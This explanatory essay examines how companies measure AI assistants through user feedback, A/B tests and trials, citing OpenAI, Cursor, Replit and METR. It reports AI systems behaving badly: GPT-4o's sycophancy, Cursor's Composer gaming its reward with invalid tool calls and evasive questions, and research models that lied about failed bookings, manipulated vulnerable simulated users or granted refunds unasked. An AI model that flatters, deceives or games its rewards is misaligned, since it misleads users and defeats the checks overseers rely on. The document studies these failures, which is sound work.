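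The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

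*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that the new version was too sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

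The A/B test may well have measured users' preferences correctly, but it was a mistake to treat those preferences as evidence of benefit. Return visits have the same weakness as evidence. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* reports that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This is only a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have used it more, but it is a good reason not to count extra use as a benefit.

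### Changes to OpenAI's review process

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

Later models scored better on sycophancy, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

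OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI used language models to grade the tests published with this update, so the graders' usual errors may affect the scores. It also built the new tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled badly, so regression to the mean could account for some of the improvement on those tests.

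These figures suggest that OpenAI reduced a fault it already knew about, but they don't show whether the new review process would catch an unfamiliar one. Better evidence would be a case where expert testers' objections stopped the release of a model that users liked, followed by an independent finding that the testers were right.

### Products that train on users' responses

Cursor has automated much of this cycle. It trains its models on live users' responses and releases new versions several times a day. Its engineers choose the rewards and the tests, so the model does not direct the process. All the results below are the company's own claims.

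Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions.

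Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model. In the same amount of work, the new one would make 790 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 303 and reject about 487, down from 700. Fewer interruptions benefit users, but the figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

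Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor turns user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and runs tests to check that the new version has not become much worse. An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
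| The agent's edit stays in the project | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it is unclear whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Users may also have complained less because they waited less, even if the code was no better.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. If a model succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks and 30 of its 40 failures are discarded, its recorded success rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures.

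At another point, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through routine monitoring and changed the reward. A model could similarly raise the first measure in the table by attempting only safe edits, which are more likely to survive. That measure would be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits attempted and tasks finished.

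Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for an agent that keeps asking questions, since users will find it annoying, but less convincing for mistakes that users don't notice. The researchers also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but both tricks they describe worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

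Replit, whose agent builds applications from written requests, gets closer to checking the work itself. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Replit draws product descriptions from anonymised records of real use. The agent builds an application from each description, and a second agent operates the application to check whether its features work. This can catch a broken button that a satisfied user has not yet pressed, but the second agent can check only what is in the test plan. The abstract of a talk by Replit's president, in Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), promises "compounding overnight gains" from this process but gives no measurements.

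Other companies can now buy a similar process. HKU SPACE's *Introducing the agent performance loop*, a repost of a vendor's announcement, describes a service called AgentCore Optimization. It uses records of live sessions to propose changes to an agent's instructions or tool descriptions, then tests them on prepared cases and in an A/B test with real users. This gives customers a sound comparison without building one themselves. But the proposed changes should improve whatever score the customer selects, so if that score is a poor proxy, the service will keep optimizing the agent for the wrong thing.

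### Assistants that learn to seek approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns mainly from ratings. They repeatedly retrained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get better ratings from simulated users. The models are old, but the same incentive still exists whenever an assistant learns from approval.

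In one setting, simulated users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. They tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

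In an experiment with simulated therapy users, only some users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these were just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test based on average ratings would also miss the harm, because the harmed users gave good ratings. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often this happens with real people.

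An assistant can learn the same habit from its memories, without any change to its weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. For example, if the memories showed that customers who got refunds left high ratings, the model might offer a refund to a customer who had not asked for one.

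When given memories written by the researchers, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned approval in the past but went against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none of the models did so. Telling the models to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers designed the memories to make these actions tempting, so the rates would probably be lower with ordinary memories.

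They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until somewhere between conversations 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the test at conversation 60, it was making far more unsafe choices. This is one series with few test requests, but it shows how a single rating can teach an assistant a bad rule. Testing only during the first 50 conversations would have missed the problem.

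### Asking people how much the assistant helped

A company could ask users whether the assistant saves them time, rather than interpret their clicks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such answers with the results of a randomised trial run by METR. The trial tested access to AI tools in general, not an assistant's changes to itself.

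Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
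|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but developers thought it had taken about 80. The 95% interval for the measured increase in time is 2% to 39%. The tools were from early 2025, and the developers knew their large, complex projects unusually well, so the slowdown does not apply to current tools or to software development in general.

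The error in people's estimates is more relevant here. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, even though they had just worked both with and without it. Someone judging a self-modification usually has less to go on, because they have not recently used the assistant without the change. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, which may help explain why it felt faster. Less effort is also a benefit, but a company should measure it separately from time.

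METR (2026) tried to update the result with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among ten developers from the original study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the tools probably make developers faster now, but considers these figures unreliable.

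The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that normally take equally long, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI saves 20% of the total time, but if the developer holds back those four tasks, the study would measure no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people.

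Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Developers may have kept some tasks out of the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says they held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

Other participants in the follow-up left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, or worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure. Trials of an assistant's changes to itself could have similar problems. For example, users who like an assistant's memory may refuse to go without it, and they may be the people it helps most.

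METR suggests assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none, so they can't choose tasks to suit the trial. But even fewer people might agree to take part, and a comparison between developers needs more participants to detect the same effect.

A survey is easier to run. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but on three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. People may be faster at tasks that matter less. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project did not really need.

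METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### What users know that graders do not

User reactions are still useful despite these errors. A user has information about the work that a test author or model judge cannot have, such as that a supplier dislikes informal emails. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out, simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. User feedback also helped OpenAI discover within days a problem with its update that its own tests had missed.

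Complaints are especially useful because users can describe what went wrong. If three people report that an assistant said it had made a booking when it had not, someone can check the booking system and fix the fault, even if those three people are not representative of all users. Comparing the number of complaints before and after a change is less reliable, because the assistant may draw fewer complaints just by sounding more confident.

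People may also complain about a change because they were attached to the old version. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how strongly some users had bonded with the models that GPT-5 replaced. A company should take their distress seriously, but it does not show that the new model gave them worse help.

Signals that arrive later tend to be closer to the outcome. The table shows what a company might record about the nightly import that wrongly continues when its file is empty.

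| Signal | When it arrives | Why it might miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts the code | Within minutes | The user has not tried it with an empty file |
| The user gives a thumbs-up | Within minutes | The assistant's explanation sounds sensible |
| The code is still in place | After a month | Nobody has noticed the missing data |
| The user reopens the task | When someone finds the fault | A colleague may fix it without telling the assistant |

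Cursor measures whether edits stay in a project, which is better than counting accepted edits, but code can stay because nobody looks at it. Someone may also remove good code because the project has changed. Comparing randomly assigned groups deals with much of this second problem, since such removals should be about equally common in both groups.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. They say Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A fault like the one in the import would appear far too late for a system that updates every five hours.

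A company can use early signals in the meantime if it checks how well they predict later ones. It could see whether the changes that raised acceptance in earlier A/B tests also reduced the number of reopened tasks. If they often did not, it should stop using acceptance to decide what to release. The check has to compare the effects of changes rather than compare users, since users who accept more edits may reopen fewer tasks simply because their work is easier.

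### Long-running comparison groups

To measure delayed effects, a company can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older version for several months. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Flattery may be pleasant in the first week and tiresome or harmful by the third month, which a company can observe directly only if the comparison runs that long.

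A long-running group also measures the combined effect of many changes, which separate tests of each change would not reveal. Suppose a company adopts ten changes, each of which appeared to raise the success rate by one point in its own test, but after six months the current version is only four points better than the old one. Some gains may have been luck, some may have faded, and some changes may have interfered with each other, as those in the GPT-4o update seem to have done.

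The group kept on the old version can be fairly small. If a company with a million users keeps 1% of them on the old version and gets one independent outcome from each user, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 percentage points around a success rate of 60%. The company still has to record the right outcome, because a longer test that records only return visits will measure more precisely which version brings people back without measuring whether the change helped them.

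People kept on an old version miss real improvements for months. The company still has to give them urgent safety and security fixes, which makes the old version less of a fixed reference. Some people will leave because they dislike the old version, and comparing only those who remain will make it look better than it is. The company should therefore also try to follow up with those who left.

To test self-modification, the company could give the comparison group an assistant that cannot write new memories or skills, while everyone else's assistant can. The company would then learn whether allowing such changes helps on average, but not whether a particular memory does, such as a note that one user's supplier insists on paper invoices, because no other user's assistant has that memory. The average could also hide assistants that get steadily worse, like the customer-service agent that learned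 to give refunds.
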